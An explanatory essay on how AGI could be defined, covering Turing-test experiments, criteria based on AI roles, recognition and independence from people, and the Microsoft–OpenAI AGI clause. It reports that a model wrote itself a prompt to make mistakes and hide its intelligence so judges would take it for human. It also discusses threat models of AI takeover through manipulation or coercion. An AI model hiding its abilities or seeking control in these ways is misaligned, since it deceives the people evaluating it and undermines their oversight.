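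A further problem is that the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without making the model any more capable. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that slang alone can't make a machine seem more human than a real person in most games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen also says that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. The Finnish experiment casts doubt on this for newer models, because ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own prompt, which included instructions to make small mistakes, forget details and try "not to appear intelligent or helpful".

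A capable machine may have to hide its abilities to pass the Turing test. Turing expected judges to ask about chess and arithmetic, but judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of Jones and Bergen's games and made small talk in 61%. One of the best reasons for identifying a contestant as human was that it didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures "humanlikeness" more than intelligence. Proudfoot's reading is also harder to defend, because a judge who picks the less knowledgeable contestant as the human is not responding to its apparent intelligence.

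### Tougher tests

Defenders of the Turing test reply that brief small talk with untrained judges is a poor version of it. A good judge can follow up on a weak answer, and developers can't train a model on the questions in advance as they can with a fixed benchmark.

Rahimov and colleagues showed how much the set-up matters by giving the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, two tests. In the easier one, people chatted with it for two minutes and said whether it was human. In the harder one, participants chatted with it and a real person side by side for five minutes. They first took a quiz on the rules, and they earned a bonus for a correct answer.

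| Model's instructions | Judges correct, easy test | Judges correct, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| None about seeming human | 68% | 93% |
| Play a human | 44% | 71% |

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which changes helped. Rahimov and colleagues also propose much longer tests with experienced judges, in which contestants might write software or build a website, but did not run them.

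It is unclear whether expert judges would do better. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting AI. Their later experiments found no consistent effect of such knowledge. It may be better to select judges by how well they detect machines. A proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would first identify people who are good at telling humans from machines, then test the machines against them.

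A machine that deceived expert judges for hours, across many kinds of work, would have shown far more ability than GPT-4.5 did in five minutes. But a machine could still fail this harder test by being too capable. If it wrote a flawless legal brief in ten seconds, an expert would know it wasn't a person.

### "I know it when I see it"

An observer who knows that a system is a machine has no reason to penalise it for being too good. The economist Tyler Cowen judged OpenAI's o3 model this way in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). He advised readers to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. "Maybe AGI is like porn — I know it when I see it," he wrote, and added that he had seen it.

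This is an informal social test with one judge and no stated pass mark. It appeals because people often recognise things they can't define, and a user who has asked hundreds of varied questions knows something a benchmark score leaves out. But other observers disagreed about the same model. Gary Marcus rejected the verdict outright in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025). Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), said he didn't know whether o3 was AGI and called it "Jagged AGI".

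The verdict also depends on what the observer asks. Within a week of Cowen's post, ARC Prize reported that o3 had scored about 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with an average of 60% for typical people (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, 2025). Cowen accepted that simple questions could trick the model. In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he said he didn't mind if others declined to call it AGI, since it still beat people on a vast range of topics.

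To find out whether "I know it when I see it" is more than one person's opinion, a researcher could give many observers the same access to a range of systems, including some that nobody thinks are AGI. The observers would record their verdicts without seeing anyone else's. For each pair of observers, the researcher could then calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more they agree than they would by chance:

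$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

- $p_o$ is the share of systems on which the two observers agree.
- $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "AGI".
- $\kappa$ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two observers each label 5 of 50 systems as AGI, and they agree on 42 of the 50, or 84%. Because each says "not AGI" 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which is very low. For comparison, when Segersven and Henttonen separately sorted their judges' reasons into five categories, they agreed on 61% of the reasons, with a kappa of 0.46, which they called moderate.

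The researcher should also ask the observers for their reasons and predictions. If two people expect o3 to succeed at the same tasks but only one calls it AGI, they disagree about the word, not the model. Even high agreement wouldn't prove the observers right. The Finnish judges widely believed that colloquial language meant a human, and the experiment could show they were wrong because it had an answer key, but there is no answer key for whether a model is AGI.

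### What a tester has to fix

The forecasting market *AGI When?* uses a "high quality" Turing test to determine when AGI arrives. One participant believed this meant that the judges would be AI experts, the human contestants would have science PhDs, and each interview would last hours. A tester has to specify these conditions before testing begins.

The rules need to specify the number of judges, how the tester chooses them and whether they can practise. The choice of human contestants matters too, because a judge can recognise a fellow student from shared knowledge such as campus gossip. An AI judge would be cheap, but its accuracy varies greatly with the task. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), the best model picked the human dialogue from a pair about 78% of the time. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that AI judges averaged 45% accuracy on spoken conversations, compared with 73% for people.

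**Duration.** The rules should set a minimum number of questions as well as a length of time, because the Finnish games show that time alone is a poor measure. Temtsin and colleagues recommend allowing about 44 minutes per game, which would have been enough for 97% of their games between men and women, but they advise against cutting judges off. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the rules of a 2002 bet between Kurzweil, a futurist, and Kapor, a software entrepreneur, on whether a computer will pass by 2029. Under those rules, three judges each interview one computer and three humans for two hours apiece.

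**Instructions.** Whoever writes the machine's prompt can greatly affect the result. Jones and Bergen chose their persona after trying five prompts on seven models. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that a rigorous Turing test could help settle commercial disputes over whether a system is AGI, but a company that wanted its system to pass could try thousands of prompts. The tester could instead have each model write its own prompt from a standard description, as Segersven and Henttonen did. The humans also need clear instructions and a reason to try hard.

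The pass mark "not significantly worse than chance" is easier to meet in a small experiment. GPT-4.5 without a persona met it with a score of 42% among the Prolific judges because it played only 76 games there. Measuring a rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 games. Turing's own standard also requires the game between a man and a woman. When Temtsin and colleagues ran that game, judges were wrong in 21 of 37 games, or 57%. This falls between LLaMa at 56% and GPT-5 at 59%, but 37 games are too few to support such fine distinctions. In the Kurzweil bet, the computer has to convince two of the three judges, according to Daily Dot. A machine with an independent 30% chance of fooling each judge would fool at least two of them about 22% of the time, so the rules also have to limit the number of attempts.

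## Defining AGI by its roles among people and its dependence on them

A relational criterion depends on a lasting arrangement between AI and people: the work they entrust to it, the status they grant it, or the help it still needs from them. A Turing test, by contrast, is decided by one conversation. Far fewer people have written about relational criteria than about capability, and much of the scholarly work criticises other people's thresholds without setting one. The proposals that set a threshold come from two newsletters and a social media post.

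### Intelligence in a social setting

Most definitions of AGI treat intelligence as something a single system has. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that this is a choice and distinguish two kinds of individualism. *Ontological individualism* is the view that an individual person or machine can be intelligent, but a firm or a society cannot. *Methodological individualism* is the practice of measuring intelligence by giving each individual a task to do alone.

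One can reject one kind of individualism and keep the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects ontological individualism. He compares machines with the combined intellectual capability of humanity and counts firms, academic communities and gossip networks as ways of increasing intelligence. A tester who puts one model into a negotiation with five people, but scores only the model, rejects methodological individualism but still treats intelligence as the property of an individual.

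The choice of method can change the verdict on a system. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 500 written cases and it gets more right than the doctors do. But on the ward, it sends nurses so many warnings that they stop reading them, even though every warning is correct. A test of the model alone would miss this. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that many of AI's unexpected harms arose because developers tested systems on tasks that left out the social environment.

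Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe a more radical account by the researcher Blair Attard-Frost, who defines intelligence as "value-laden cognitive performance". On this account, an agent, its surroundings and the people measuring it produce intelligence together, and somebody's values determine what counts as performing well. Studying intelligence this way is like studying a cell in a living body rather than in a dish. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that the account may be harder to turn into a test and makes systems working in different settings hard to compare. For these reasons, it would be hard to use in a contract that ends a licence when AGI arrives.

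Neither account sets a threshold for AGI, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that the concept is worth keeping. Someone could still build a threshold from these accounts. For example, a system might count as AGI if, in most kinds of team, adding it helped as much as adding a competent person. If a clinic handles 60 cases a week, 70 with an extra clinician and 65 with the AI instead, the AI helps half as much as the extra clinician there. The observers would be the team and the people its work affects, since patients may notice problems that the count of cases leaves out. A researcher would need many teams and would have to assign the AI to some of them at random, because teams that volunteer for it may be unusually good at using it.

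*Unsocial Intelligence* is more definite about who should choose the definition. Calling someone intelligent both describes and praises them, so any definition involves a judgment about what is worth being good at. The people who now make that judgment for AGI are mostly technical experts who influence how companies build AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people AI will affect to take part too.

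Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that publishing the reasons for a definition would be enough, and compare it with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of the panel's summary for policymakers, and readers need specialist knowledge to see how the choices in such a report could have been different. They suggest using elected representatives or citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue, rather than holding a referendum on every detail. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, has since proposed an assembly, independent of both AI companies and national governments, to consider how fast AI should advance. A similar body could also consider what AGI means.

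### Roles that people grant

Another approach defines AGI by the role people give it. Morris and colleagues provide the most detailed list of these roles in their levels of autonomy, which describe how people and AI divide a task.

| Level | Role of the AI | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A person does everything | Sketching on paper |
| 1 | Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Checking grammar |
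| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents |
| 3 | Collaborator | The person and the AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does subtasks | Making scientific discoveries |
| 5 | Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant (none existed in 2023) |

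Morris and colleagues did not intend these levels as a definition of AGI. They argue that greater ability "unlocks" the higher levels but doesn't determine which one people choose. For example, even when self-driving cars can go anywhere, a driving examiner will still want the learner to steer. In their view, an AGI would still be AGI whether people used it as a tool or as an agent.

Someone who disagreed could define AGI as a system that people employ at Level 5. An auditor could partly check this by looking at which actions the system can take without approval. But Level 5 also implies that the AI does what people intend without constant supervision and consults them when it should, and a reckless company could give full permissions to a system that does neither.

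In *Toward a Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, says AGI arrives when "it makes economic sense to keep your agent running continuously". He compares AI to a child who can gradually spend longer away from its parents. When he wrote the essay, in July 2025, coding agents could work for 5 to 20 minutes at a stretch. An agent worth leaving on all the time would need to learn from experience, manage its memory, set itself useful goals, contact its user when necessary and avoid costly mistakes. Shipper doesn't propose a test for any of these abilities, but treats the user's decision to leave the agent on as evidence that it has them all to some extent.

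He likes the definition because it is observable, binary and irreversible. It is fairly observable, since AI companies know how long their customers' agents run, and customers could explain why in a survey.

This criterion may not be binary, though. An agent that runs continuously may be worth the money for a stock trader but not for a florist, so the definition needs to specify how many users must find it worthwhile, and which ones.

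The claim that it is irreversible is weaker still. Suppose an agent costs $24 a day to run, and leaving it on produces $30 a day of useful work that its owner wouldn't get by starting it only when needed. The owner gains $6 a day. If the price of computing doubles, the owner loses $18 a day and should switch the agent off, although it is as capable as before. Shipper's definition depends on whether leaving the agent on is worth the money, so it can stop being met even though, as he argues, nobody can uninvent the technology.

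A reader of the essay pointed out that fridges and servers also run continuously. Similarly, if computing became cheap enough, people might leave a mediocre agent on because switching it off was too much trouble. Shipper partly addresses this by saying that the agent must keep thinking, learning and acting between conversations. An observer would therefore have to check both whether the agent was on and what it did overnight.

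### One model at two insurers

The same model can meet a role criterion at one organisation and not at another. For example, a hypothetical criterion might require an AI to make at least 80% of the decisions in a full-time job for six months without a person approving them first. If two travel insurers buy the same model to assess claims and give it the same instructions and access to documents, it might still meet the criterion at only one of them.

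Insurer A lets the model settle any claim below $2,000. Staff decide the larger claims and check a sample of the small ones after payment. At Insurer B, the model recommends paying or refusing each claim, and a clerk must approve the recommendation.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims the model settles without prior approval | 9,000 | 0 |
| Share | 90% | 0% |
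| Role on the autonomy scale | Expert | Consultant |
| Meets the criterion after six months? | Yes | No |

A capability threshold would classify the model the same way at both firms, because its abilities are the same. Under the role criterion, it is AGI at A but not at B, and B's managers could make it AGI by changing a setting and waiting six months. This is a reasonable way to describe who runs the claims department, but a strange way to classify the machine the insurers bought.

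The two firms may also be more alike than their rules suggest. If B's clerks spend ten seconds on each claim, they don't have time to read the files. If they also overturn only 50 of the 10,000 recommendations they receive each month, the model's recommendation stands 99.5% of the time. But careful clerks would overturn the same number if the model made only 50 mistakes. An auditor could distinguish the two cases by slipping some faulty recommendations into the queue and counting how many the clerks catch.

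Published figures about AI at work rarely include this kind of detail. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) mentions Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September. This shows that Claude has a large role, but not whether people decide what to build, review the code or approve its release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. The people best placed to observe a model's role are therefore often employees of the company that made it.

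### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about which roles people should ever give AI. Their dispute illustrates how much the choice of role matters in a definition of AGI, though none of them was trying to define it.

Mills (2026) reported on the dispute, which was already under way, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* on 25 November. Her sources said it was a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She also collected earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research groups and give orders to the humans in them.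 He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Other executives had already objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

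Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he distinguished between governing society and completing a task. He, too, called letting AI govern "a terrible idea", but his view was mixed on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program. He compared AI government to autocracy and said that even if a central authority decided things more efficiently, this would not justify giving up self-determination. He also accepted that society may need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next generation of AI.

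A definition that required people to have "handed decisions to AI" would be useless unless it specified which decisions. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *Being Against Handoverism* that AI already has some power, and gives his own coding session as an example. A definition that required AI to govern a country, on the other hand, might never be met, however capable AI became, because people might refuse to let it. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deceptive behaviour, uses a standard between these two in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). It defines "AI Handoff" as the process by which humans hand over "significant decision-making power". To use this as a threshold, someone would have to specify which decisions are significant.

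The dispute also affects whether an AI's roles are a good guide to its ability. Mills attributes to Amodei and others the argument that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to let it take control becomes irrational. If most people came to accept this argument, AI's roles would follow its ability fairly closely. Altman holds that people should stay in control even as AI becomes more capable. If his view prevails, an AI could outperform everyone at everything and still not meet a role criterion.

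Observers disagree about what Amodei really thinks. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with his earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. This disagreement matters less for a role criterion, which tests what people have let AI do, because a chief executive's opinions are only indirect evidence of that.

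A harder problem is that nobody may ever formally grant the role. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will inevitably replace people as the driving force in society. He despises this consensus and says people hold it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (*The Harvard Crimson's OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans (2026)*). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected AI to rule humanity and did not prefer this outcome but could see no alternative. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Laws and job descriptions could then stay the same while ministers went on signing every decision,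 as the clerks do at Insurer B, without being able to judge any of them.

### Recognition as someone who counts

A person can rely on an AI system for years and still regard it as equipment. A definition based on recognition would require people to treat the system as someone who matters. Unlike the judge in a Turing test, they would know that it is a machine.

Philosophers have discussed this kind of recognition as a question about moral standing. A being has moral standing if others should consider its interests for its own sake. The usual way to decide is to name a property that matters, such as the ability to suffer, and check whether the being has it. Mark Coeckelbergh, in the 2010 paper *Robot rights?*, and David Gunkel, in the 2012 book *The Machine Question*, point out that this is difficult because people disagree about which property matters and nobody can directly observe another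 being's experience.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel propose starting from relationships instead. On a relational account, people give a being moral standing through how they live with it, speak to it and respond to it. For example, one of two pigs from the same litter might have a name and sleep in a family's kitchen, while the other has a number and goes to slaughter. The animals are nearly identical, so any difference in how people regard them comes from the relationships.

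Neither philosopher was defining AGI, and moral standing is a poor sign of general intelligence, since even newborn babies have moral standing. Legal personhood is a poor sign too. New Zealand granted it to the Whanganui River in 2017, and companies have long been able to own property and sue. A definition of AGI based on recognition would need a kind of recognition that presupposes broad ability. One possibility is that courts let an AI serve as a child's guardian or as the trustee of an estate, since those jobs can involve almost any kind of problem.

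Legal recognition would be easy to observe because courts and public registries keep records, but social recognition would require surveys and long fieldwork. Researchers could study whether people keep promises to the system when nobody would know if they broke them, or whether colleagues object when a manager plans to delete it. They would have to distinguish concern for the system from people's own inconvenience, since people also complain when a company withdraws their favourite software.

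Critics of relational accounts object that if recognition creates moral standing, enslaved people seem to have had none in the societies that refused to recognise them. Defenders can reply that they are explaining how societies assign standing and need not endorse every result. They can add that arguments basing standing on properties such as reason have an equally bad record, since slaveholders claimed that the people they enslaved lacked reason.

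This reply helps the ethical theory more than it helps a definition of AGI. If a society can be wrong to withhold recognition from an AI, there must be a reason. If the reason is that the AI can understand, plan or suffer, it would be simpler to include those abilities in the definition.

### Independence from people

The remaining proposal comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who suggested in 2025 that AI is AGI if it could continue civilisation by itself after every human disappeared. Buterin supposes that the AI is given robot bodies, so it could qualify even if nobody has built them.

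In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a similar milestone in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, but hers requires the robots to exist. She calls it a completely self-sufficient AI population, which consists of AI systems and the physical infrastructure they need. It qualifies if the AIs could keep copying themselves until they reached physical limits, even after every human suddenly died. A population can qualify even if no single system in it would. Cotra offers this milestone as a replacement for arguments about whether AGI already exists, because she thinks people have watered the term down.

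To stay switched on, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power grid, the data centres and eventually the robots themselves. To make more copies, they could at first write more efficient software, but later they would need more hardware, which would mean mining very pure quartz, making silicon wafers, etching chips and constructing buildings and power stations. Over longer periods, they would need to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require science well beyond what humans know.

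Partial automation does surprisingly little to end an AI population's dependence on people. If the population runs on a million chips and 10% fail each year, only 48% are left after seven years without replacements. If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and robots can do 999 of them, a factory owner would call the process almost fully automated, and it would be very profitable. But if only a human technician can realign one essential machine, production without people stops when that machine drifts out of position. The population then survives only if the AIs can invent a way around the missing step before their chips wear out. Cotra expects a period in which people still do a few scattered tasks and nobody is sure how irreplaceable those people are.

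She thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten (by early 2036). These forecasts are her personal judgments, not the output of a model, and they are bold because she also wrote that AI clearly lacked the necessary abilities at the time.

Cotra gives two main reasons for choosing this milestone. First, it is closely connected to the danger she studies, in which AI takes over the world. AIs that killed every human before they could maintain themselves would soon stop working too. Second, it makes disagreements visible. Two people can agree that AI does "virtually all cognitive tasks" and mean completely different things, but they are much less likely to misunderstand each other about whether AI could run mines and power stations for centuries with nobody alive. Cotra suspects that many people who say AGI is already here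 would find her ten-year estimate crazy.

Unlike Buterin's definition, Cotra's depends on deployment. An AI that could run every power station would not qualify if people still ran them and the necessary robots did not exist. Morris and colleagues, who count potential rather than deployment, would see this as a defect, but Cotra calls it a "feature". She expects that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers will race to automate because automation will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. She argues that AI companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can, face little regulation and could take over the work of slow suppliers.

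Someone who expects the delay to last for decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor do for AI in the wider economy, therefore disagrees with Cotra about what will happen, not about what the term means. This is an advantage for forecasting but a disadvantage for comparing two models, because a strike by electricians could postpone the milestone without making either model worse.

Nobody can observe self-sufficiency directly, since the full experiment would require everyone to die. Inspectors could trace the supply chain and list every task that no machine can do. Engineers could also leave one plant unattended for a month and see what broke. A month's success would not show that the plant could run indefinitely, because stored spare parts can hide its dependence on people for years. The observers would have to include grid operators, mining firms and chip makers in many countries, and few people who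 now test AI models have access to any of these.

### Roles and recognition as marketing

Companies have an interest in how people see their products and may be able to manufacture the relationship that a definition requires. Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2017 that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot made by Hanson Robotics. Under a definition based on legal recognition, this publicity event might have counted as the arrival of AGI. A company could also give its chatbot a job title, or meet Shipper's criterion more easily by selling an agent that stays on by default.

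Marketing can understate an AI's role as well as exaggerate it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. If he is right, a company's description of its AI as a mere tool is no better evidence of its role than Sophia's citizenship was of hers.

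One reply is that a definition could count only roles in which the organisation is liable for the AI's errors. An announcement at a conference costs almost nothing, but an insurer that lets a model settle 9,000 claims a month pays for the model's mistakes. If the insurer keeps the arrangement after an expensive failure, it probably has good reason to trust the model. Marketing also affects claims about capability, as when Jensen Huang announced AGI without naming a test. Independence is the hardest of these relationships to fake, because a system that needs people to repair its power stations depends on them, however it is marketed.

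The reply works less well for recognition. Designers can encourage attachment by giving an AI a warm voice and having it remember birthdays, and the attachment may cost users a lot of money and cause them a lot of grief. Their feelings are real even if a company set out to produce them, and on a relational account that could be a reason to treat the AI with some care. But the attachment is not evidence that the AI can do anything beyond providing companionship.

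### Verdicts that differ between cultures

If one country requires a human to approve every insurance claim and its neighbor does not, the same model can be AGI in one and not the other. Beliefs matter too. Mills reports that Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Voters who agree with him might refuse to give any AI authority, whatever its abilities.

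People within one country can also disagree sharply. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the general public. A survey on which roles AI should have would get very different answers at a San Francisco AI company and in a small town in Maryland.

But something can vary from place to place and still be a matter of fact. A couple may be married under the law of one country and not another, and a judge in either can determine their status. A contract or forecast could likewise specify AI that makes most claims decisions at Irish insurers. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues might see this variation as a strength, since any single worldwide standard would reflect the values of whoever wrote it.

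This is a good defence of a role criterion as a description of a society, but not of a machine, because a model does not become less intelligent when it is used in another country. Cotra's milestone is less affected, since whether a turbine works does not depend on culture. Local law could still determine when anyone is allowed to replace the people who repair it.

### Danger before or after the milestone

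People may give an AI a role long after it becomes dangerous. Castro describes reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether some of the companies' internal models are safe to release. A model that its developer has not released has no public role, no legal standing and no ability to maintain itself, but it may still be able to attack computer networks. In the lecture that The Harvard Crimson covered, Ball argued that AI's roles already lag behind its abilities. He thought that if believers in the silent consensus had heard five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would have predicted much more unemployment and loss of human power than has occurred.

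A system can also have authority over people without being general. For example, a bank may let a simple program freeze customers' accounts, although the program can do nothing else. The program has more authority over those customers than most advanced chatbots have over anyone, and it can do real harm.

Self-sufficiency would also come too late as a warning. Cotra accepts that AI might take over while it still needs people for physical work, perhaps by manipulating or coercing them into doing it. She says people should introduce safeguards before an AI population is obviously self-sufficient.

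Defenders of relational criteria can answer that danger depends on access as well as ability, so a safety team needs to know more than a model's test scores. A model that only advises a claims clerk cannot empty the insurer's bank account, but the same model with authority to make payments might. Morris and colleagues therefore assess risk by considering a system's ability and autonomy together. They associate AI used as a tool with people losing their skills, and AI acting as an agent with misaligned goals and concentrated power.

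Cotra similarly uses her milestone to ask how a hostile AI would try to become self-sufficient and what signs of the attempt people would notice. Any AI would need control of electricity, chips and robots to survive without humans, so unexplained attempts to obtain them would be a warning even if the AI was still years from being able to run them alone.

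## Deciding who declares that AGI has arrived

Whichever criterion a definition uses, someone has to declare that a system has met it. Until April 2026, that declaration could have moved billions of dollars between Microsoft and OpenAI, because some of Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology were due to end when AGI arrived. The companies reportedly changed the test for AGI in 2023, added outside judges in 2025 and stopped tying those rights to AGI in 2026.

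### From a licence to a profit test

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) said it would pay for its research by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology. OpenAI's stated mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, so it had a reason not to sell AGI to one company in advance.

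The contract became public only in May 2026, as an exhibit in a trial. Lopatto and Field (2026) report that it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is nearly the Charter's wording, but the contract uses the singular "system", so a group of narrow programs could not qualify together. OpenAI's 2019 announcement had described a system that would be much harder to build, one that masters more fields than any one human, each to a world expert's level.

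OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. A declaration would have let OpenAI regain control of its most valuable technology. But OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's money and computers, so it might instead have delayed a declaration that its mission called for.

A 2023 agreement reportedly made an early declaration much harder. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents that OpenAI gave investors put those profits at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition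 to the older definition, so a lucrative but narrow product would still not have counted as AGI.

Microsoft gained most from this change, because AGI could not end its rights until OpenAI's systems could generate enough profit to pay it in full. But the test was less objective than the dollar figure suggests. The reported wording requires only the ability to earn $100 billion, which an audit of past accounts cannot establish. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it had forecast profits of $10 billion a year for ten years, Microsoft could have disputed the assumed prices, the number of customers and whether ten years was a fair period.

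The target may also have risen over time. California Insider reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put the company's target return at $92 billion, rising with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Four increases of 20% would take $92 billion to about $191 billion. If the AGI test was tied to the amount investors were entitled to, a model could have fallen further short of AGI each year just because OpenAI was slow to pay them.

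By 2025 the two chief executives disagreed about how close AGI was. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sam Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare it, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella doubted that anyone could achieve it. Each man's forecast matched his company's interest. Neither thought highly of the term, and The Decoder notes that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025.

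### The expert panel

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI but would no longer make the final decision, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft also received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's reorganised business.

A verdict from the panel that AGI had arrived would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, if that access had not already expired in 2030. If the payments came to $5 billion a year (an invented figure), a verdict in January 2027 instead of January 2030 would have saved OpenAI $15 billion. Microsoft would have lost that income and recovered only about $4 billion of it through the increased value of its stake in OpenAI.

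The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration of AGI, and OpenAI from the suspicion that it had declared AGI early to save money. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. If the panel had used the 2019 definition, it would have had to decide whether "most" work meant tasks, jobs, hours or wages, and honest experts could have reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

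It is also unclear what would have happened between a declaration and a verdict. Under the announced terms, Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last "until Artificial General Intelligence", but the revenue share was to last until the panel verified AGI. If the panel had deliberated for a year, OpenAI might have argued that the exclusivity had already ended.

On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people about their own deal. They wrote that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged" but did not include the definition, so investors could not tell from the statement what the rule was (OpenAI, 2026).

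### Fixed dates

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
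| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Where OpenAI could sell access to its models for use in other software | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |

The new deal let OpenAI sell through Microsoft's competitors and capped what it would owe. Microsoft no longer had to worry that a declaration would cut off its income, and it stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that OpenAI's plan to sell on Amazon's cloud prompted the talks, so the AGI clause may not have been the main problem. Aguilera Briones cautions that neither company has said the trigger was unworkable.

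Dates removed the dispute because neither side can move the 2030 date by making an announcement, and both can calculate in advance what the deal is worth. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with the line "Welcome to the AGI era", its lawyers did not have to work out whether the slogan counted as a declaration, as they might have under the October terms.

In exchange, the companies gave up any link between the deal and what the technology can do. If OpenAI builds a system in 2027 that does nearly all human work, Microsoft will keep its licence for five more years. OpenAI had already conceded much of this in October, when it extended the licence to models built after AGI. That extension ended the 2019 idea of keeping AGI out of Microsoft's licence, even before the trigger was removed. The April terms also removed the commercial reason for having the panel, which would have been a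 rare outside check on a company's claim to have built AGI.

### AGI in Musk's lawsuit

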